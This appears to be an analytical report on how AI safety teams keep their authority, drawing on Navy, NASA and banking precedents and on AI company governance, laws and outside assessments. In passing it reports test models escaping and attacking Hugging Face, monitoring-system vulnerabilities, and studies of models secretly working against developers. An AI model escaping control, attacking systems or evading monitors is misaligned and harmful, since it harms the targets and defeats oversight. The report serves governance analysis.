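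Most teams had finished by early summer. Each had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and this rule may have given the security team more influence than the extra engineers did. If security staff judged whether a team had met the criteria, they could keep product developers from their usual work, but they would not have had that power if each team's manager made the decision.

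Anthropic says the effort also overlooked evaluations, where the incidents happened, especially evaluations involving outside partners. Extra engineers help only with the problems they are assigned, so a company also needs people with the time and standing to ask which problems have been missed.

A smaller change at Anthropic concerns authority more directly. The company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed an automated warning about a training environment as a false alarm, and the flawed environment had stayed in use, so it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. This resembles making waivers harder to get at NASA. The change requires far less staff time than assigning 150 engineers, but it could still affect decisions after everyone has gone back to their usual jobs.

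### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of "gambling with our lives". The post spread so widely that readers could take it as evidence of how Anthropic treated its safety staff after the incidents.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is weak evidence about the influence of safety staff. He worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had been at the company for four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, which makes it less likely that money influenced what he said. According to The Next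 Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

The reaction of someone who stayed is more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. According to Fortune (2026), he added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Evidently, a senior safety employee could say this in public while working there. But Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, so his example does not show what would happen to a junior colleague who thought otherwise.

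### Why the responses differed

| Incident | How it became known | Safety staff beforehand | What changed for them | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Users and journalists | Ethics team already cut from about 30 to 7 | Ethics team closed; central office kept | No gain reported |
| xAI's Grok, May 2025 | Users | Two or three on the AI safety team | Promise of prompt reviews and a monitoring team | Unclear; another failure by July |
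| xAI's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Users, then a nonprofit's estimate | Small team; three senior leaders leaving | New safety jobs advertised | Unclear; head of research and safety left in February |
| Anthropic's test incidents, disclosed July 2026 | Its own search, after OpenAI's disclosure | Established researchers and monitoring tools | Pauses, blocking classifiers, rules for outside testers | Most pauses ended by 31 August; classifiers and rules stayed |

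The amount of harm does not explain these differences. Grok's images probably hurt far more people than Anthropic's test incidents, yet Anthropic stopped more of its work. Anthropic's leaders may have been reacting to what the incidents implied about later models, since if a model can break into a company by mistake, a more capable one could do much worse. An offensive chatbot is easier to treat as a problem with one product.

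Who discovers an incident seems to matter more. When users discover it, the company has to respond to a public complaint, and removing the offending feature may be enough to end it. Anthropic had to reconstruct what had happened, and only people who understood its models could do that, so the search gave them work that executives needed. The search also let Anthropic write the first account, which was too generous to its models. Outside involvement helped correct that account before METR began its investigation, because Anthropic found the January incident while preparing to hand over its files.

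xAI probably faced the greatest legal risk. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations after the image scandal. The company's response followed the law closely. X said it would block sexualised images of real people in places where they were illegal, and the Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. Legal pressure can therefore change a product and create jobs dealing with the police without giving safety staff a say over harms the law permits.

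The explanation that fits the cases best is how strong the safety staff were before the incident. Anthropic already had people who could build classifiers and search hundreds of millions of records, so it could use a few weeks of attention to build lasting tools. At xAI, a team of two or three would have struggled to use such attention even if Musk had offered it. The simulation of NASA's technical authority produced a similar result.

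Evidence from three companies cannot establish that stronger safety staff cause a stronger response to incidents. Executives who value safety are likely both to hire more safety staff and to respond more forcefully to an incident. Stronger teams also find more incidents, so a company with three safety employees might not have found any incident to respond to.

The difference in sources also makes the contrast between Anthropic and xAI look larger than it is. Anthropic describes its own response at length, while most of what outsiders know about xAI's safety staff comes from former employees and a plaintiff. An equally detailed account by a disappointed former Anthropic employee might make the two companies look more alike.

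## Which internal arrangements keep safety staff's authority in quiet periods?

If safety staff need to be strong before an incident in order to benefit from it, something has to keep them strong in quiet periods. Reason (1997) thought a bad accident could make an organisation take safety seriously, but that the effect was too often short-lived. He thought a lasting safety culture grows gradually out of everyday practices. Companies can choose many of those practices, and the US Navy has used a particularly demanding set of them for decades.

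### The Navy's submarine safety programme

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. A failed pipe joint had probably let seawater into the engine room. During the submarine's last maintenance, the shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints and found 14% of those tested substandard, but the Navy sent the submarine to sea. Within two months of the sinking, the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* reports that in almost 50 years the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under the programme.

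The drop in submarine losses after 1963 was probably not luck. The Navy lost three submarines to accidents between 1946 and 1963, and at that rate it would have lost six or seven in the next 40 years. It lost one, the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. If losses occurred at random at the old rate, the chance of losing one or none in those 40 years would be about 1%. The Navy also improved its submarines in other ways, so SUBSAFE may explain only part of the drop.

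The loss of the Scorpion is weaker evidence for the programme than it seems. The Navy had postponed the submarine's safety inspections to shorten an overhaul. But Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

SUBSAFE divides power among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for each submarine's cost, schedule and quality. A technical authority sets the standards and approves a list of acceptable designs, from which the managers must choose. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and can challenge both groups. A manager who is short of time can therefore pick the fastest design on the list but cannot add an unsafe one to it.

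To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone can verify from observations, measurements or tests. It cannot certify a weld that has no record, even if the weld is perfect. Inspectors don't have to prove that a submarine is dangerous, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove that the shuttle Columbia was.

Audits are partly peer review. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities, who take what they learn back to their own workplaces. Auditors also examine headquarters, where staff have to correct the problems they find. Everyone at headquarters who works on the programme, from apprentices to admirals, attends annual training. They watch a video about the Thresher and, according to Sullivan, listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The training gives people who joined long after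 1963 some sense of what the rules are for.

The programme is also narrow. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and recover from flooding, and leaves fire, weapons and reactor safety to others. Managers may find strict rules easier to accept when the rules apply to only part of their work.

SUBSAFE still became lax. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and the next year it made the safety and quality office independent. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several components failed. A senior review group then found complacency "fostered by past success", and that people were starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Auditors, who had previously checked only individual submarines, began to audit facilities and headquarters too.

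The Navy started this review about 20 years after the Thresher sank. It had not lost another submarine to flooding in that time, and the Challenger accident, which happened after the review began, only added urgency. The review is good evidence that an organisation can notice and correct its own drift in a quiet period. It also shows that the 1963 rules were not enough by themselves, and that the independent safety office cannot explain the programme's first two decades of success.

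AI companies could not simply copy SUBSAFE. The Navy issued SUBSAFE's basic requirements in 1963 and collected them, with 37 changes, in a manual that was still in use in 2003. An AI company's requirements may be out of date within a year. The Navy also has no commercial competitors, although it did have deadlines, as the Scorpion's shortened overhaul shows. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from people who ran it or admire it.

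### A separate reporting line and budget

In a quiet period, the head of a product or research programme may want to spend the safety budget on something else. If safety staff have a separate reporting line, the programme head would have to persuade a more senior executive to cut the budget, and the safety staff would probably hear about it and object.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered it crucial to separate the people who manage costs and schedules from those who own the technical requirements. It found SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, relatively immune to budget pressure, whereas NASA's programme managers had to weigh safety against cost and schedule themselves. Partly for this reason, the board recommended an Independent Technical Authority for NASA.

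A new reporting line for safety staff has to include the people who do the daily checks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA's reforms after Challenger left out the safety staff at the agency's human space flight centres, who still reported to their centre's director. An AI company would repeat this mistake if its head of safety reported to the board of directors while its evaluators still depended on the head of research for promotion.

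A separate budget gives less protection against cuts to the whole organisation. When the submarine safety programme was 40 years old and widely admired, Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had gained only 300 after departures. He was worried that, with further mandatory cuts, it might not be able to support and check submarine work properly.

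A safety team's budget at an AI company must include computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had to rely on an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. If a company instead promised the team a share of its current computing capacity in writing, and made someone outside research responsible for delivering it, that share would be harder to withhold quietly. Executives could still change the share, but they would have to decide to do so.

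### A power to stop

Safety staff who can block a launch are likely to keep their authority in quiet periods, mainly because the launch has to wait for their signature even when no executive is thinking about safety. Staff who can only advise have to persuade somebody every time they want a delay.

When the Navy certifies a submarine, the programme manager presents the evidence with the technical authority and the safety office present. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The senior officer who signs the certificate must confirm that all three agree and must discuss any dissent.

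Having several reviewers helps only if they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three rely on the same test report, it may be no better than 60%. More reviewers also cause more delays. If each one wrongly objects to 5% of safe launches, three independent reviewers will hold up about 14%. These figures are invented, but a company that gives more people the power to stop a launch will face the same trade-off.

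A power to stop work can also be purely formal, for example when employees expect to face consequences for using it. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. NASA also had an anonymous reporting system, but employees still had difficulty getting dissenting views to senior managers.

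It is hard to interpret how often safety staff use their power to stop work on a model. A record with no stops may mean that engineers fix problems in advance or that evaluators are afraid to order a stop, and frequent stops may mean that reviewers see models too late. The most useful record would describe a few stops that executives disliked and what happened to the staff who ordered them.

### A named risk officer

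A chief risk officer is an executive who manages risk across a whole company. The post should last longer than an informal sponsor's support, because when a risk officer leaves, the company has a vacancy to fill. Banks provide the best evidence on whether such officers make a difference.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets of the US banking system in 2007. They built an index of each bank's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. It combined six measures:

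- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether the officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Tail risk here means the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, and its average across the sample was 4.7% a day. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

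A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, so the officer may not be the reason it takes fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and ran further statistical tests, which suggested that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. They acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

They also examined banks after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which caused some of them unexpectedly large losses. Risk functions became stronger across the industry after 1999, but the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 strengthened theirs no more than the others did. Despite their losses, those banks had weaker risk functions than the others for the next decade.

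Share prices are another reason to expect neglect in quiet periods. Banks with stronger risk functions had higher share returns during the crisis, but Ellul and Yerramilli found no such link in normal years. Executives whose pay depended on the share price therefore had little immediate reason to support a strong risk officer until a crisis had begun, when it was too late to appoint one.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), however, found that banks held more of the new, risky derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. Its explanation is that the officers encouraged derivatives as a way to earn more for a given level of risk, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk.

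Both findings can be true, because a bank can appoint a chief risk officer without giving the officer power. All the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so having one can't explain why some banks did better than others in the crisis. In 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at 43.5% of the banks. At some of the others, the appointment may have reassured traders without restraining them.

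The studies also measured different things. A bank can use derivatives to reduce its risk or to add to it, so larger holdings don't necessarily mean larger losses on its worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives-trading businesses had stronger risk functions, perhaps because those banks had more risk to manage. In a later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul (2015) concluded that a strong risk function can limit the risk of extreme losses when it fits the bank's business model and culture.

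An AI company could make the banks' mistake by appointing a risk officer and then releasing riskier models because it feels protected. The officer's rank, pay and access to the board would be better evidence of their influence than the announcement of their appointment.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works, and reports to the board instead of to executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as the third of three lines in a model of risk management. Product teams are the first line and manage the risks of what they build. Risk specialists, such as a safety team, are the second line and help and challenge the product teams. Internal auditors check the other two lines.

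Auditors could help a safety team without matching its scientific expertise. They could check whether evaluators received the final version of a model, how many days evaluators had to test it, and whether managers answered their objections before the launch. A regular audit would produce these records in a quiet year as well as after a breach. The board could then see whether testing time had fallen, for example from six weeks to one, even when every test had gone well.

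Schuett warns that internal audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors may fail to recognise a bad practice. Capture seems most likely if the chief executive controls the auditors' budget or decides which findings reach the board. The studies he cites link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls, but they come from other kinds of business, and auditors who are good at catching fraud could still miss a model's ability to deceive its testers.

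Auditors also need clear rules to check against, because an AI company with vague ones could pass every audit. The Navy learned that it could not "audit in" requirements, and that the people who verify compliance need equal standing with the programme managers and the technical authority.

### Capability thresholds set in advance

Safety staff can get agreement on a capability threshold in a quiet period, when executives don't yet know which product it will delay. When a model later reaches the threshold, as Astra did at OpenAI, the staff can point to that agreement and don't have to win the argument from scratch.

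*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a stricter design that links a measure of the risk to a measure of how well the safeguards work. A company might decide, for example, that if a model completes 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, its filters must block 99% of attempts to misuse it (both figures are invented). If the filters block only 95%, the company pauses. It should choose the two numbers together, based on how much harm it is willing to risk, and add a safety margin in case the tests understate what the model can do.

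Nobody can tell whether 99% is strict or lax without a stated limit on acceptable harm. All 12 companies in that assessment scored below 25% for defining one. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Evaluators then have to argue about what the rule means when they need it to settle a dispute.

Thresholds can also draw attention away from dangers that nobody has listed. Most of the companies scored close to zero on plans to identify unknown risks. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn that good test scores do not establish safety, because accidents can arise from interactions between a model, its users and the organisation. For example, the model that breached Hugging Face was dangerous partly because of the environment OpenAI was testing it in.

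The most obvious weakness is that companies can rewrite their own thresholds. Safety staff would be in a stronger position if a company had to publish its reasons for each change and wait some months before applying a looser rule to a model it had already trained.

### Near-miss reporting

In quiet periods, safety staff have no recent disasters to point to, but they may be able to point to many smaller failures. A reporting system that collects these failures and shows them to the people who control budgets is the most direct replacement for the attention an incident would bring.

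The Navy requires a report to headquarters within 24 hours of any significant problem with SUBSAFE requirements. The report must describe what happened, the apparent root causes and the immediate response. The Navy also sends reports of significant problems to every organisation responsible for SUBSAFE work, so shipyards can learn from each other's mistakes. NASA also had a system for sharing lessons, but managers could choose whether to use it.

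*Engineering a Safer World* cites research that compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. A good safety information system was the second-best way to tell them apart, after senior managers' concern for safety. This may partly be because managers who care about safety are more likely to pay for such a system. The book also notes that these systems often fail after their founders move on, a problem they share with informal influence.

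The FAA's experience with near-collision reports suggests that people report less when reporting can get them into trouble. Managers should reward staff for reporting and worry when a busy team reports nothing.

People must also interpret the reports as warnings. Kroll and colleagues recommend critical self-evaluation after near misses, and want organisations to accept and reward unusually critical people. At an AI company, an evaluator could present each near miss with an estimate of what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed. The estimates would be rough, but they would make it harder for executives to treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked.

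AI companies have an advantage here, because monitoring tools can detect many small failures without waiting for an employee to report them. But if the tools produce 10,000 alerts each week, executives will learn nothing from the total. Somebody has to choose the few that matter, and that person will have considerable influence over what the company believes about its own safety.

### What AI companies have promised

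Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks when SaferAI, a nonprofit, rated the frameworks in December 2025. It scored each one on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Scores for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, varied widely. The median was 20%, but a company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 75%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

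These scores are based on published documents, so a company with good unpublished procedures would score badly, and a company could score well while ignoring its published rules. A low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot hold the company to specific commitments than that its safety staff are weak. SaferAI's staff also helped write the standard they used for the scoring.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's risk officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided together with the chief executive whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. This gave the officer much more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. As a co-founder,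 he was hard to ignore or dismiss, but he also had a strong interest in the progress of the research he was supposed to restrain.

*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This removes the commitment when competition is closest, which is also when safety staff are most likely to need it.

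One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Another is that a promise gives safety staff little protection if executives would break it under pressure. But SaferAI's staff had already warned that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could all lower their standards together, each citing the others as its reason for continuing.

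The rewrite happened in a quiet period, before Anthropic's leaders knew of any of the incidents they disclosed that summer. Having a named officer and the best-rated framework in the industry did not protect the company's most demanding commitment. However, Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security work two months after the rewrite, and it paused evaluations and some training that summer. Its leaders could still stop work without the pledge, but safety staff no longer had a written rule to cite if those leaders did not want to stop.

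Google DeepMind relies more on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that could review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Losing one council member is easier to recover from than losing a trusted officer. But council members usually have other jobs, and when several bodies could make a decision, it may be unclear who should have objected. According to the ratings, most companies had this problem, and their frameworks often left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

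The December 2025 ratings no longer describe Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. SaferAI's staff had already found that some commitments weakened between versions without a clear explanation. They recommended that companies record and justify changes, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Employees who join a safety team after a rewrite may also struggle to tell.

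### Separate or merged safety teams?

The main argument for a separate safety team is that when safety and research are merged, a leader with research deadlines can settle disagreements before anyone more senior hears of them. OpenAI's merger of the two carried this risk.

The main argument for merging, which Mark Chen made at OpenAI, is that safety staff can influence a model earlier. Merging may also discourage engineers from deciding that safety is somebody else's job. Traders reportedly relaxed in this way when their banks appointed risk officers.

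People who favour merging often cite the Navy's nuclear-reactor programme, Naval Reactors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the programme's technical authority was responsible for safety and did not simply leave it to an independent safety organisation. Its engineers therefore could not treat safety as another department's concern. The programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

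Naval Reactors merged safety with engineering and kept both separate from programme management, so the people who set its technical requirements were not responsible for delivering a ship on time. SUBSAFE has a similar separation. Its safety and quality office sits inside the Navy's undersea warfare directorate, whose head certifies submarines after major maintenance, but the office can still stop the certification.

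The most important difference in OpenAI's merger is that one vice president is responsible for both safety and research. Even if Mia Glaese protects the safety staff, a successor with other priorities would inherit the same control. Naval Reactors reduces that risk by appointing its director for at least eight years, while OpenAI's Preparedness team had at least three leaders in less than three years.

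The best compromise is probably to place safety specialists beside the people who build models, but have someone without a launch date to meet decide the specialists' pay and promotions. A smaller independent group could sign off on launches, using the specialists' evidence and some tests of its own. This would cost more than either a separate or a merged team, and a company with only a few qualified evaluators might be unable to staff both groups. Such a company could seat the specialists with the researchers and give someone outside research control of their budget and the power to stop a launch.

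## Can outsiders and the law keep safety staff's authority in place?

Executives can undo most of the internal arrangements that protect safety staff without asking anyone outside the company. They can lower a threshold, cut a budget or merge a safety team with research. An arrangement is harder to undo when an outsider has demanded it, because executives must then persuade that outsider or risk breaking a public promise or a law.

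Suppose evaluators want three more weeks to test a model, and a product manager wants to launch it on Monday. If the test is only company practice, the evaluators have to convince the manager that it is worth the delay. If a regulator must receive the results before launch, the manager also needs the test finished by then, even if they disagree with the evaluators about the risk, and somebody has to sign a document describing what the tests found.

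An outside demand can also shift influence from the safety team to lawyers, who often decide what a company must do to comply and may accept a report that the evaluators consider too thin. Provan, Rae and Dekker's observations of safety professionals suggest that such staff can be busy all day without reducing anyone's risk, and a badly designed law could create more such work.

### The agreements behind OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

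OpenAI's board-level safety committee has had outside backing since the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI had first proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* also attributes several changes to its talks with the attorneys general.

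In return for not objecting, both attorneys general obtained commitments about safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair cannot be a director of the corporation but may attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
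- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

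The committee already had much of this authority. The agreement refers to a board resolution of September 2024 and says that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The agreement mainly made that authority harder to remove, because OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it. These terms apply whether or not there has been an incident, as do the requirements that OpenAI's leaders meet Bonta's office every quarter and publish a report on the company's mission every year.

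The power to halt is limited in both agreements, which mention halting the release of models and AI systems but not halting a training run or an internal test. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. The committee may have a broader power in practice, because it oversees development as well as release, and OpenAI also promised it an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters. The contract that defines this right is not public.

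### How the committee has used its power

When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Some evidence has appeared since then. In May 2026, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring.

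Kolter testified two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the committee did not need an incident on that scale to delay a release. Its requests for data may help evaluators more than a formal veto would, since each request gives them time to run another test and a reason for it that a product manager cannot easily dismiss. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, whether OpenAI's own safety staff asked for the delays, or how long they lasted, and a three-day delay would show much less influence than a three-month one.

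The committee also depends on the company for information. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the smaller escapes that preceded the attack. Its members are all part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that they had their own staff. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If other directors share his view, the committee may ask few difficult questions in a quiet year.

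It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports head of safety Saachi Jain's explanation of the decision but does not mention the committee.

The committee's independence also depends on who sits on the two boards. By September 2026, Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the corporation's, and OpenAI had until late October to designate another. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, has joined its board. His appointment would meet the requirement if he stays off the corporation's board. It would also give the nonprofit a second director who can question an evaluator's methods, since Kolter is a machine-learning professor.

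### The September pledges to let assessors in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded assessors in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi, both companies pledged to give the assessors access like an employee's.

OpenAI had already let outsiders test its models, but on restrictive terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers had escorts and used computers that could not leave the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI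 said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced four longer projects. The details below come mainly from the company and the assessors, as quoted by thezvi and in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

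| Assessor | Subject | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff approved by OpenAI | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with possible redactions |
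| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; researchers approved by OpenAI | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

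Apollo's project alone could involve 24 months of one person's work, compared with at most six weeks in the summer pilot. The publication terms have also improved, because Apollo is allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

### Do the assessors have employee-level access?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also objected. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw assessors negotiating for small improvements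 in access, although Altman had promised them much more.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, quoted METR as writing in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project would be narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded assessment exists yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

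OpenAI has a reasonable case for some limits. An assessor who reads every Slack message will see trade secrets, salaries and private complaints along with evidence about safety. The restrictions on conversations are harder to defend, because an evaluator whose manager has ignored a warning might not ask OpenAI's permission to tell an assessor about it.

What the assessments cover matters as much to safety staff as the access assessors get. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests miss a kind of deception, the employees who run those tests can use the report to ask for more people and computing power. But thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could publish an excellent study of a model without learning that executives had overruled the staff who tested it. Transluce's planned second project comes closest to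 such a check, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results affect release decisions.

The assessments began after several incidents. They can continue without more, but OpenAI has committed only to pilots. Apollo's four months will probably end in the spring of 2027. A company that has lost interest by then could decline to renew the agreements without having to announce a cut.

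### What the EU Code of Practice asks of a company

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives AI companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements. The Code's chapter on safety and security deals directly with who manages risk inside a company, which few other rules do.

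The chapter separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and giving assurance that the whole system works. A company can choose how to divide these among its board, executives, operational teams and auditors. But the Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient, in which the executive who supports and monitors risk management, such as a chief risk officer, must not also be in charge of research or product development.

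This is relevant to OpenAI, which put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. Because she is responsible for research, she could not fill the role described in the presumed arrangement. OpenAI could give that role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, or argue that another structure works as well. Its safety staff could still cite a European document if they wanted a more separate reporting line.

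The Code asks the company's management to make sure that the people with these responsibilities have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team needed more computing power, but the company's leaders refused its requests for GPUs. The Code's requirement would be hard to enforce in a case like this, because "appropriate" is vague and a regulator in Brussels would struggle to say how many GPUs are enough.

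The Code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of this include leaders who take risk seriously, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for the people who assess risks. Companies can survey employees anonymously on whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. They should remind workers of the whistleblower policy every year, and must not retaliate against workers who go to the authorities with well-founded concerns about severe risks.

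All of this applies in quiet periods, when an annual survey might be most useful. If 80% of evaluators said one year that they could challenge a launch and only 50% said so the next (invented figures), the board would have a warning that incident counts could not provide. Culture is also the part of the Code that a company can most easily satisfy with paperwork alone. It can circulate a policy, run a survey and record that it has done both, so regulators would learn more by asking what changed after the survey.

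### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest requirements are for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law allows a looser rule to take effect immediately, but safety staff who oppose a change know that the company will have to justify it publicly.

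Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. This gives evaluators a regular deadline that doesn't depend on a launch or an incident. The requirement also covers models before release, when they are easiest to change.

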